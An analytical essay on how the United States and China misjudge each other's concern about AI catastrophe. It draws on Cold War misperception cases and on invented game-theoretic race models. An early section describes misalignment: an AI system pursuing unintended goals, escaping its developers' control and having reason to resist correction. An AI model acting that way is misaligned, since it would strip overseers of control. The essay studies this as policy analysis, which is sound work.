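# How the United States and China judge each other's concern about AI catastrophe

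## What it means to misjudge how a rival sees AI catastrophe

The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems, and each government treats AI as central to its rivalry with the other. Each also has some reason to fear what AI could do if its makers lost control of it, but neither can easily see how much the other fears this. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that without information about the other side's testing and guardrails, leaders in both countries will "assume the worst" and believe the rival is sacrificing safety in a reckless race to build the most powerful system. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, wrote in July 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing and their governments had agreed to open a dialogue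 on AI. He proposed a limited exchange of safety practice that he calls "AI safety in parallel".

He is making a prediction about leaders, and he offers no survey or document showing that they think this way. If they do, it matters, because a leader who thinks the rival is reckless has less reason to be careful. Caution would add little safety and might mean losing the lead.

### The terms

Misalignment is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and escapes their control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways this can happen. Developers may state an objective badly, and the system then follows what they wrote instead of what they meant. Or they may reward the right behavior in training without knowing why the system produced it. Many different goals can lead to the same good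 behavior in training but to different behavior in new settings. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do great harm as a by-product, for instance by using up resources people need. Since almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and no off switch, the system would also have reason to resist correction. How likely this is remains in dispute. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

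An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on a scale that hurts every competitor, whoever built the system. It differs from an ordinary loss to a rival, such as China reaching a decisive military capability first, which would hurt the United States and benefit China. If a Chinese system escaped its makers' control and did enough damage, both countries would lose. Rendall and colleagues therefore say that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

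Racing means choosing speed over precautions to reach a capability before a rival. It raises the danger because, as Rendall and colleagues argue, building very advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race also shortens the time left for work on misalignment and draws money and staff away from it.

A first-order belief is what an actor believes about the danger, and a second-order belief is what it thinks another actor believes. Trump expressed a first-order belief in November 2026, when an interviewer for the CBS program *60 Minutes* reminded him that heads of AI companies themselves mention a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports his reply that the risk was less real than people say and could be managed. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as adding in the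 same interview, "And China has no guardrails, by the way." Strictly, this is a claim about Chinese rules. It becomes a second-order belief only when someone infers from a lack of rules that China lacks concern, and people make that inference so easily that they seldom notice it.

### Four things to get wrong about a rival

The most obvious error is to misjudge how likely a rival thinks catastrophe is. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a wide range of informed opinion, from people who see AI as a "normal" technology that will take decades to spread to people who expect an explosion of machine intelligence within a few years. Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, says he tried to prepare the government for the whole range. An American official would make this error by placing Chinese leaders at the wrong point on that range.

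Two governments can agree on the probability of AI catastrophe and still weigh the loss differently. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials understand the danger but consider defeat worse, so briefing them on misalignment would probably change little.

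A rival may also be unable to act on its worry. In the United States, Sullivan points out, private companies drive AI development, and many of them compete with one another, so a frightened president would still need their cooperation. A Chinese analyst who sees American companies rushing and concludes that nobody in Washington is afraid has mistaken the government's limited control for a lack of concern. Americans, in turn, could mistake slow progress in China for caution. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's, and a laboratory short of chips moves slowly whether or not anyone in it is worried.

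An observer can be right about probability, weight and ability and still misjudge the rival's willingness to race despite its worry, because that willingness also depends on what the rival expects the observer's own country to do. American examples are easy to find. Wang, who co-wrote the warning about "Better dead than Red", had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win "the AI War"; by November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and was writing about humanity losing control of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in a September 2026 essay that AI could escape human control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reads the same essay as arguing that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) quotes a researcher who had just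 resigned from Anthropic as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

A small example shows how this can be rational. The figures are invented. Take a government that is worried in earnest. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 4 percent if both countries are careful, 12 percent if one of them races and 20 percent if both do. It counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, falling behind a racing rival as a loss of 20, and getting ahead of a careful rival as a gain of 5. If both countries race, neither gets ahead. The government can then work out what to expect from each choice:

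| What the other country does | Result of being careful | Result of racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It races | −29.6 | −20 |
| It is careful | −4 | −7.6 |

(The top left figure, for instance, is a 12 percent chance of losing 100 plus an 88 percent chance of losing 20.)

So this worried government races if it expects the other country to race, and holds back if it expects the other country to hold back. A dismissive government, which puts the chance of catastrophe at zero, races in both cases, because racing avoids a loss of 20 if the other country races and gains 5 if it holds back. An observer whose own country is racing will see both kinds of government race, and so cannot conclude from a rival's racing that it dismisses the danger. The two governments would act differently only toward a country they believed was holding back, which an observer in a racing country never gets to see.

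### Whose beliefs

"China believes" and "the United States believes" are shorthand that can hide differences among each country's leaders, officials, laboratories, scientists and public. These groups also have different powers. A president can sign an agreement or tighten export rules, while a laboratory decides whether to hold back a model it is about to release.

Statements from late November 2026 fairly represent the range of American views. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports Wang's essay, in which he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Shortly before, Trump had told a summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely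 good", though with "some bad elements" that need watching. The public leans toward worry. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a Pew poll from March 2026 in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but the question was not about catastrophe, and poll respondents do not set policy. A Chinese reader could form a very different impression of American concern depending on which of these views they encountered.

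Chinese views vary too, and an outsider has more trouble telling who speaks for whom. Samm Sacks writes in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (an Arabic-language column on what the West has missed about AI safety in China) that in September 2026 the minister of state security described AI as a threat to the country's political and ideological security. A report linked to China's internet regulator, released the same month, covered catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. Both are official in some sense, but they concern different dangers. Scientists are even harder to place. China's AI safety body, known as CnAISDA, brings together prominent experts to represent the country abroad and advise the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged its claim to government support credible but its exact relationship to the government unclear. *What do Chinese scientists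 think about risks from AI?* adds that experts in the Chinese system will generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent figures sometimes repeat a message on instruction. A Chinese scientist's expressed worry is therefore evidence of that scientist's views but only weak evidence of Xi's, and expressed calm may not be good evidence even of the scientist's own views.

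### Three positions

Those who think that misperception is large and matters say Americans are racing against a China they have largely imagined. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that policymakers and technology executives have turned China into a "two-dimensional mirror" for their own fears and hopes about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction", partly because the story could make itself true. Rendall and colleagues also fear that China, which does not appear to be racing now, may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. On the Chinese side, a text from Tsinghua CISS,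 a security studies center at a Beijing university, similarly complains that talk of a race rewards speed and deepens mistrust.

Much of this argument, however, is about China's aims rather than its concern about catastrophe. A government could have no interest in racing to AGI and no particular fear of it either. Evidence that China wants factory automation more than superintelligence corrects the American belief that China is racing to AGI, but it doesn't show whether Americans also misjudge how Chinese leaders see catastrophe.

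Others hold that each side reads the other about right. The case that Americans read China correctly appears in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They recall that the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War came from a failure of simple safety measures at Chernobyl, which authoritarian bungling then made worse, and write that Beijing's hurry has invited disaster before. On this view, an American who assumes the worst about China is being realistic. The case that China reads Americans correctly rests on what Americans say in public. Trump has called warnings of catastrophic AI risk a "hoax", as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* noted when Xi came to the White House in September 2026 and asked that AI remain under human control. A Chinese official who took the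 president at his word would not be misjudging him. But Beijing might read Washington correctly while Washington misreads Beijing.

People who think incentives matter most say the race would continue even if each side knew what the other thought. Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that "logical geopolitical and economic objectives" drive each country. A guest on 80,000 Hours argues that if China fielded an unreliable weapon that reacted in a tenth of a second, where humans need minutes, the United States might have to field one too, whatever its generals thought of the risk. In the invented example above, raising the gain from getting ahead from 5 to 15 makes the worried government race even against a country it knows to be careful, because racing now brings +1.2 and caution still brings −4. People who hold this view can still favor a deal, and Brundage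 and Werner want Trump to strike one with China. But the deal would have to change the incentives to race, because reassurance alone would do little.

One common American argument can belong to either of the last two camps. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes the claim that China would race whatever the United States did, so the United States should race too. Someone may believe this because they think Chinese leaders don't care about catastrophe, or because they think the prize is so large that those leaders would race even if they did care. The reason matters because evidence of Chinese concern should change the mind of someone who holds the first view, but not of someone who holds the second.

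### What would count as evidence

The misperception view claims that the error is large and that it affects how much caution people choose. To test the first claim, a researcher would have to ask people in one country what a particular group in the other believes, ask that group the same question, and compare the answers. To test the second, a researcher would have to correct the error and see whether people then choose more caution. If they didn't, the result would be consistent with the incentives view, even if the error were large.

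If each side reads the other about right, the gap between a rival's perceived and actual concern should be small. This view would also gain support if a government skipped precautions that would barely have slowed it down. Low concern would then be the most likely explanation, since neither fear of losing nor lack of means could account for the choice.

The best test of the incentives view is a group of competitors who already know that their rivals are worried. American AI companies come close. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him, so they almost certainly knew of one another's fears. Yet they turned to the government to slow development. This supports the incentives view,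 though companies under commercial pressure may be a poor guide to how states behave.

Even a real Chinese slowdown would be hard to interpret. If the United States slowed down first, Chinese laboratories might do the same simply because they had fewer new American models to learn from, but it would look like deliberate restraint by a worried rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories trail American ones by six to seven months and would trail by thirteen to fourteen if they could not learn by following them closely.

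## How rivals misread each other, with three Cold War cases

A government that wants to know whether its rival fears AI catastrophe has to rely on speeches, published rules, the behavior of laboratories and secret intelligence. Most of this evidence is ambiguous, so a lot depends on what the observer already believes. Political scientists and psychologists learned much of what they know about such judgments during the Cold War, when the danger was nuclear war. The comparison is useful because nuclear war, like AI catastrophe, threatened both sides no matter who started it.

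### Spirals and deterrence

The standard work is *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by Robert Jervis, an American political scientist. Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts get out of hand. In the deterrence model, conflict escalates because an aggressor thinks its opponents are weak or irresolute. The remedy is firmness, and concessions do harm because the aggressor takes them for weakness. The usual example is Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, neither side wants to attack, but each arms because it can't be sure of the other. Each sees the other arming, and both end up less safe. Firmness makes this worse, and the remedy is reassurance. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

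Formal models show that uncertainty alone can produce a spiral, but Jervis added a psychological step that makes it worse. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms anyway, the government sees no reason for the rival to be afraid, so it concludes that the rival is aggressive.

The scholars Kenneth Booth and Nicholas Wheeler call the ability missing here "security dilemma sensibility." It means seeing that fear may lie behind a rival's acts, and that one's own acts may have caused the fear. In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Jackson wants American officials to ask how every new base agreement, tariff or arms sale affects China's view of American intentions, and how far every unwelcome Chinese move is a response to an American one. Jackson, who worked in the Pentagon under President Obama, doesn't claim that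 fear explains everything. He is unsure whether either country's intentions are purely defensive, and he describes opinion-makers in both capitals who try to sound tougher than each other because nobody wants to look weak.

With AI, a spiral would take the form of faster development. Suppose the United States tightens its controls on chip exports to protect a lead that it means to use for safety work. Officials in Beijing don't see that purpose, or don't believe it. They see an attempt to hold China down, so they tell Chinese laboratories to hurry. If American officials think their own caution is obvious to everyone, they will conclude from this hurry that China doesn't care about the danger.

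The deterrence model can also be applied to AI. If Chinese leaders dismiss the risk of catastrophe, an American slowdown would give them the lead without making anyone safer. Jervis argued that a state must judge what its rival is like before choosing between firmness and reassurance, and in the AI case people disagree about that judgment.

Jervis also wrote that people commonly make the mistake of fitting new evidence to what they already believe, and of seeing a rival government as more united and more calculating than it is. An American who sees China this way will treat one Chinese company's careless release as Chinese state policy.

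### Character and circumstance

People tend to attribute other people's actions to character and their own to circumstances. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph from the US Army War College Press, Abbe (2026) writes that Americans who hear someone argue for a position take it for the speaker's real opinion, even when they know the speaker is being paid to argue it.

Her political examples are more worrying. During a truce in Vietnam in 1967, American policymakers took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as proof that Hanoi still had aggressive intentions. The United States was also sending in more troops and supplies, but the policymakers didn't see that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion about them. In Iraq in 2003, American officials purged senior members of the ruling party because they assumed these members were true believers loyal to Saddam Hussein. The purge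 made the transition to a stable government much harder.

The same misreading could happen with AI. When an American company releases a model after hasty testing, Americans attribute the haste to pressure from investors and competitors. When a Chinese company does the same, they may conclude that China doesn't care about safety, although Chinese companies have competitors too. Chinese observers can make the same mistake about American companies.

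Despite this bias, explanations based on a government's character can still be right, because some governments are reckless. Drexel and Kelley offer such an explanation when they argue that authoritarian bungling invites disasters like Chernobyl. Answering their argument requires evidence about how Chinese institutions handle danger.

### Two kinds of mirror

Intelligence analysts use "mirror-imaging" to mean the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks as one does oneself. An analyst who makes this mistake asks what she would do in the rival's place and answers from her own values and information. During the Cold War, hawks often accused doves of it. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, dismissed the 1960s hopes of convergence between the Soviet and Western systems as a "myth" and the détente of the 1970s as an "illusion".

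Another kind of misreading is mirror-image perception, in which rivals hold similar distorted views of each other. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American social psychologist who spoke some Russian, visited the Soviet Union and in 1961 published an account of what people there thought of the United States. He found that their distorted picture of America was curiously similar to the American picture of them. Each side saw the other as the aggressor and thought the other's government deceived its own people, could not be trusted, and followed a policy that bordered on madness. Bronfenbrenner warned that such beliefs could become self-fulfilling.

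The names are so similar that writers mix them up. Baroch's "mirror-image fallacy" is mirror-imaging, and Abbe uses "mirror imaging" for both. But they predict different errors about a rival's attitude to AI:

| Observer | Prediction from mirror-imaging | Prediction from mirror-image perception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried about catastrophe | Thinks the rival is worried too | Thinks the rival is reckless |
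| Not worried about catastrophe | Thinks the rival is not worried either | Thinks the rival is reckless |

The bottom row does little to distinguish the mechanisms, because both predict that someone who isn't worried will expect an unworried rival. Trump belongs in that row, since he plays down the risk and says that China has no guardrails. People who are worried themselves are more useful cases. Drexel and Kelley take catastrophe seriously and think that Beijing is courting it, as mirror-image perception predicts, though they may also simply be right. Sheehan expects leaders on both sides to assume the worst about each other, which mirror-image perception also predicts. Mirror-image perception therefore seems to fit the American debate about who fears catastrophe better than mirror-imaging does, but a handful of public statements is thin evidence.

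The belief that China is racing to superintelligence looks more like mirror-imaging. American companies openly want superintelligence, and an American who assumes that any capable rival must want it too is projecting that aim onto the rival. *Transformer* made roughly this complaint when it described China as a mirror for American hopes and fears.

The two errors can occur together because one is about what the rival wants and the other is about what it fears. An American who makes both will imagine that China shares American ambitions but not American misgivings. This combination is bad for caution, since such a rival would pursue the same goal and take any risk to reach it.

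One study that Abbe reports may help explain why people would assume that a rival shares their ambition but not their worry. American adults said what they would prefer in a military standoff in the South China Sea and what they thought Chinese citizens would prefer. They generally wanted de-escalation and expected the Chinese to want escalation. But those who saw themselves as similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who saw little similarity fell back on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and seeking dominance. Perhaps Americans think all great powers are ambitious but see caution as a product of their own institutions. This is a guess, and testing it would take a survey with separate questions about what a rival wants and what it fears.

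### Americans and Chinese as observers

Abbe's monograph is about military competition in general and not about AI. She argues that American and Chinese observers go wrong in different ways.

The American weakness, in her account, is egocentric bias, the tendency to start from one's own point of view and not adjust it enough. In one experiment, a "director" told each participant to move objects in a grid, some of which the director could not see. About 65 percent of the American students moved the wrong object or had to ask which one the director meant. Only one Chinese student did so, on a single trial. But a similar experiment with British and Taiwanese adults found the same biases in both groups.

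Chinese observers seem better than Americans at taking another person's point of view in tasks like this, but they are more hostile toward the other country. In 2016 survey experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, people in both countries thought their own side's military moves were defensive and the other side's offensive, but Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more negatively than Americans judged Chinese intentions. American opinion of China has since worsened. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and Abbe thinks Americans may now be closer to Chinese levels of suspicion.

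Abbe thinks the usual advice in such a situation, to put oneself in the rival's shoes, can backfire because people imagine a rival's thoughts using what they already believe about the rival. The exercise brings out common interests among partners who trust each other, but among competitors it brings out the ways the other side might cheat. In one study it made people readier to lie to their opponent, since they felt they had to protect themselves. If the opponent notices the lying, the distrust becomes justified. The exercise also made Kertzer's Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate in response to an American de-escalation, because they read the American step as weakness.

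In another experiment, Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, had some Americans explain why climate change or illegal immigration seemed dangerous to them, and had others guess at the explanations. People who shared the sense of danger guessed better than chance, but those who didn't share it did no better than chance, although they seem to have tried. If this carries over to AI, an official who thinks that losing control of AI is science fiction will also have trouble working out what frightens a worried rival, even if they try.

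Abbe recommends finding out what the rival thinks instead of imagining it. In 2020, General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, had information that the Chinese government feared an imminent American attack, so he didn't need to be good at imagining its fears. He telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that no attack was coming.

The part of the monograph on cultural differences is weaker than the part on competition. Many of the experiments compare students, and Abbe often has to use Japanese, Korean or Singaporean participants in place of Chinese ones. She cites a 2024 comparison of American and Chinese participants on twelve cognitive tasks that found very few differences. She also grants that this research mostly leaves out incentives and institutions, which probably matter a great deal to what a senior official says and thinks about AI. The finding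 that competition makes people worse at reading each other is better supported, since it appears in both Western and Chinese samples.

### Did Soviet leaders think they could win a nuclear war?

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, review its secret material on Soviet strategic forces and write a competing assessment. The group, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war "could be fought and won". Pipes also argued in public that Soviet leaders did not regard such a war as mutual suicide and expected the better-prepared country to survive and win. This case is the closest of the three to AI because the dispute was about whether a rival feared a catastrophe that would hit both sides.

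Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. American analysts thought of nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent, and Team B argued that they had assumed Soviet generals did too. This was a reasonable concern.

After the Cold War, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study the Pentagon commissioned from the contractor BDM, collected interviews with former Soviet officers, military analysts and arms industry officials. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* and set its findings against Pipes's claim. A 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study had shown that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. One general remembered a 1972 exercise at which Soviet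 leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had to push a button, he trembled and asked his defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

Team B was right that the Soviet Union prepared to fight a nuclear war and tried to get ahead of the United States. But *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis based on the interviews, explains these facts differently. Informed Soviet officers thought a meaningful victory was out of reach. They wanted superiority because they considered an even balance unstable and believed they would be safe only with a margin. The arms industry added to the buildup by delivering more weapons than the armed services had asked for. From Washington, it was hard to tell a frightened military with an overgrown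 arms industry from a confident one. An observer has the same difficulty judging whether a country that is building AI quickly is frightened or confident.

The Soviet officers made a similar mistake. Nearly all the officers Hines interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, partly because American missile silos were lightly protected and close together, so the missiles seemed to make sense only if the Americans meant to fire first. Documents from the time confirm that this fear was real. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* reports a secret speech in which Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB, said the agency's main objective from 1981 was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The fear also had some basis, since American war plans included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming, as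 Burr and Savranskaya point out.

Several facts complicate what looks like a clear case of mirror-image perception. Team B held a minority view. Hines writes that almost all American experts thought Moscow had no wish to start a nuclear war but would try to win one if it came. Two former defense secretaries, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, told him in 1991, with the benefit of hindsight, that the Soviet leadership had accepted deterrence. But the minority view gained influence when prominent members of Team B, including Pipes, later joined the Reagan administration. Americans also erred in the opposite direction. A government can believe that its rival fears war and still fail to see what the rival might do out of fear. American officials came to play down the chance that the Soviet Union would strike first if it thought an American attack was coming. According to the interviews, a preemptive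 strike remained a Soviet option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

The witnesses are imperfect sources too, because they were speaking years later and had reasons to make themselves look sober. Hines had no access to the relevant archives to check their accounts. The witnesses contradicted each other on whether the Soviet Union ever deployed "Dead Hand", a system for launching missiles automatically if the leadership was dead. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not convinced by its findings on the arms industry. Still, the witnesses largely agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war, which seems the study's safest finding.

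Hines thinks that the American misjudgments had little effect on the arms race, because Soviet weapons building responded so little to anything the United States did. He thinks the danger was that they might have misled an American president in an extreme crisis. His conclusion challenges the view that misperception drives races, since it implies that the race would have gone on without this large error about a rival's fears. But his argument covers only the Soviet half of the race. The people who misjudged Soviet fears were American, so the obvious place to look for an effect is in what the United States built, and Soviet indifference to American policy isn't evidence about that. The same applies to AI. If chip supplies and domestic competition set the pace of Chinese laboratories, correcting American beliefs about China won't slow China down, but it might still slow the United States down.

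I would put less weight on the comparison when it comes to how likely such an error is today.

By the 1970s the effects of hydrogen bombs were well established, and a Soviet general who thought his country could survive thousands of them was ignoring the evidence. Experts still disagree about whether AI is likely to escape human control, so a government today can dismiss that danger without ignoring established facts. This makes it more plausible now than it was then that a rival really does dismiss the danger.

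Hines's own experience suggests how such errors last. As an analyst in the early 1980s, he stressed and overstated the Soviet military's preparations for conventional war to counter the view that it would use nuclear weapons almost casually. He later found people citing his argument as evidence that Soviet generals were reckless warmongers. He writes that analysts who pointed out that the evidence was ambiguous were attacked more fiercely than the two camps attacked each other.

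### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev was soon boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimates of the late 1950s projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, and the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

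The analysts had little direct evidence, so they worked out how many missiles Soviet industry could build and assumed that Moscow would build something like that number. This was mirror-imaging, because they assumed that Soviet aims matched American ones. Khrushchev's first intercontinental missile was huge, slow to fuel and expensive to base, so he deployed only a few while he waited for a better one, and he hid the weakness by boasting. American interests also contributed to the mistake. The Air Force wanted more missiles and gave the highest estimates, and Kennedy wanted a campaign issue. Even after learning the truth, the Kennedy administration went on to order a force of about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

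The claim that China is racing to superintelligence resembles the missile gap because in both cases people infer a rival's intentions from what it could do. A Chinese company or official who exaggerates China's progress could make the error worse, as Khrushchev did. But the missile gap isn't evidence about whether rivals misjudge each other's fear of catastrophe, because that dispute wasn't about Soviet fear. The Cold War error was also unusually easy to correct, since satellites could count missile launchers. Satellites can photograph a data center too, but the picture won't show whether the owner is training a superintelligence or running a shopping app.

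### The Soviet biological weapons program

In both of these cases, Americans thought too badly of a rival. In the 1970s they made the opposite mistake. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons but had no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program, much of it under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents that included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

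In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

The American mistake came partly from mirror-imaging. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, and it was natural to suppose that Moscow would reason the same way. From 1980, however, the United States publicly voiced suspicion that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. That suspicion turned out to be right, and anyone who had attributed it to mirror-image perception would have been wrong.

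While the United States kept its word and gave the Soviet Union too much credit, people on the Soviet side made the opposite error. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command at Biopreparat, wrote after he moved to the United States that he had believed the Americans were running a secret program too, until he toured their former sites in 1991. This false belief also made it easier for people on the Soviet side to justify their own cheating.

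The case is a reason not to treat a rival's promises about AI as proof of its concern. If both governments promised to keep advanced AI under human control, and neither could check whether the other complied, the promises would be about as informative as the Soviet signature of 1972. The case also shows that people can understand a danger well and carry on anyway. Few people knew more about what anthrax and smallpox do than the staff of Biopreparat, who developed them as weapons.

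The outlook for AI looks somewhat better, because a government that secretly skips precautions against losing control of an AI system puts its own country at risk from the start. Biological weapons mainly threaten the people they are aimed at, although they can also kill at home, as they did at Sverdlovsk. A government worried about losing control of AI therefore has a reason to keep its word that the Soviet Union lacked. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much the government thinks it would gain from a secret lead, and on whether it believes, as Alibek did, that the other side is already cheating.

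## Race models in which a rival is believed to be reckless

A state's false belief that its rival is reckless raises the danger only if the belief makes that state less careful. Game theorists' models of AI races, most of which assume a trade-off between safety and speed, help show when this happens. The models give different answers about what a worried state should do when it expects its rival to race, and a small example shows why.

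### Two worried states

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two states are trying to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be careful or to race. The winner gains 1 and the loser gains 0. A catastrophe costs each state L, whoever caused it, so L measures how bad a state thinks a catastrophe would be. If both make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. A state that races against a careful rival wins with probability 0.9. Each state's payoff is

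(1 − risk) × chance of winning − risk × L

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff if L = 4 | Payoff if L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 2% | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| This state races alone | 15% | 0.165 | 0.615 |
| Only the rival races | 15% | −0.515 | −0.065 |
| Both race | 20% | −0.40 | 0.20 |

A dismissive state (L = 1) does better by racing whatever its rival does. For a worried state (L = 4), care beats racing by 0.245 if the rival is careful, but racing beats care by 0.115 if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival will race, the two choices are equally good when (1 − p) × 0.245 = p × 0.115, which makes p about 0.68, and the worried state races when p is higher than that.

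Suppose that both states are worried, but each thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the other is dismissive and will race. Both then race, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 20 percent and lowers each state's payoff from 0.41 to −0.40.

Even a small correction can prevent this, but it has to cross the threshold. Lowering the 75 percent to 65 would make both states careful, while a larger correction, from 95 percent to 75, would change nothing. Each state also has to be right about what its rival will do. Even if each knows the other is worried, they can still race if each expects the other to race out of fear.

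How much suspicion a state can bear depends on how worried it is:

| L | When a state with this L races |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Always |
| 3 | If it puts the chance that the rival will race above 0.41 |
| 4 | If it puts that chance above 0.68 |
| 5 | If it puts that chance above 0.85 |
| 7 | Never |

A state's choice depends on its beliefs about the rival only when L is between about 2.1 and 6.3. At lower values it races even if it trusts the rival, and at higher values it holds back even if it thinks the rival is reckless.

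### What a second racer adds

If the risk when both race is 30 percent instead of 20, the payoff from joining a race at L = 4 falls from −0.40 to −0.85, while being careful against a racing rival still brings −0.515. The worried state is then careful whatever the rival does. Even if two worried states were each certain, mistakenly, that the other was reckless, both would still be careful.

When the rival is already racing, joining in raises a state's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.5, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe. The belief matters if the better chance of winning is worth the extra risk. At L = 4 it is worth an increase from 15 percent to about 22.6 percent and no more, and 20 percent is below that line while 30 percent is above it. (With the 30 percent figure, suspicion can even make a state more careful. A state with L = 2 would race against a careful rival and hold back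 against a racing one.)

In practice, how much a second racing project raises the risk depends on why AI systems fail. If each project had an independent 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, two would bring the risk to about 28 percent, and a worried state would stay out. If both used the same training methods, which would fail for both or for neither, the second project would add little risk and the worried state would join. Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models, which is a reason to expect shared flaws. But a second racer also leaves the first less time for precautions, which raises the risk. I don't see how anyone could reliably estimate either effect yet.

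Many published models assume that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer adds little or no risk. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, relies heavily on this assumption. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The invented example is a prisoner's dilemma at L = 1. The post argues that the AI race stops being one when doom is likely enough. A state that builds alone gets the prize if its system is safe and doom if it isn't, so it prefers a mutual pause once the chance of doom times the loss exceeds the chance of success times the prize. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom must be above 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1 percent.

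The game is then a stag hunt, like the invented example at L = 4. Each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. A state that expects its rival to build will still build unless doom is certain, because joining in adds no risk. In a comment under the post, the author accepts that this could change if a loser's misaligned system could also cause doom. Pausing might then become the only stable outcome over a range of high probabilities of doom. Both players in the post's model have the same payoffs and face the same chance of doom, so studying false beliefs about a rival's concern would require adding them to the model.

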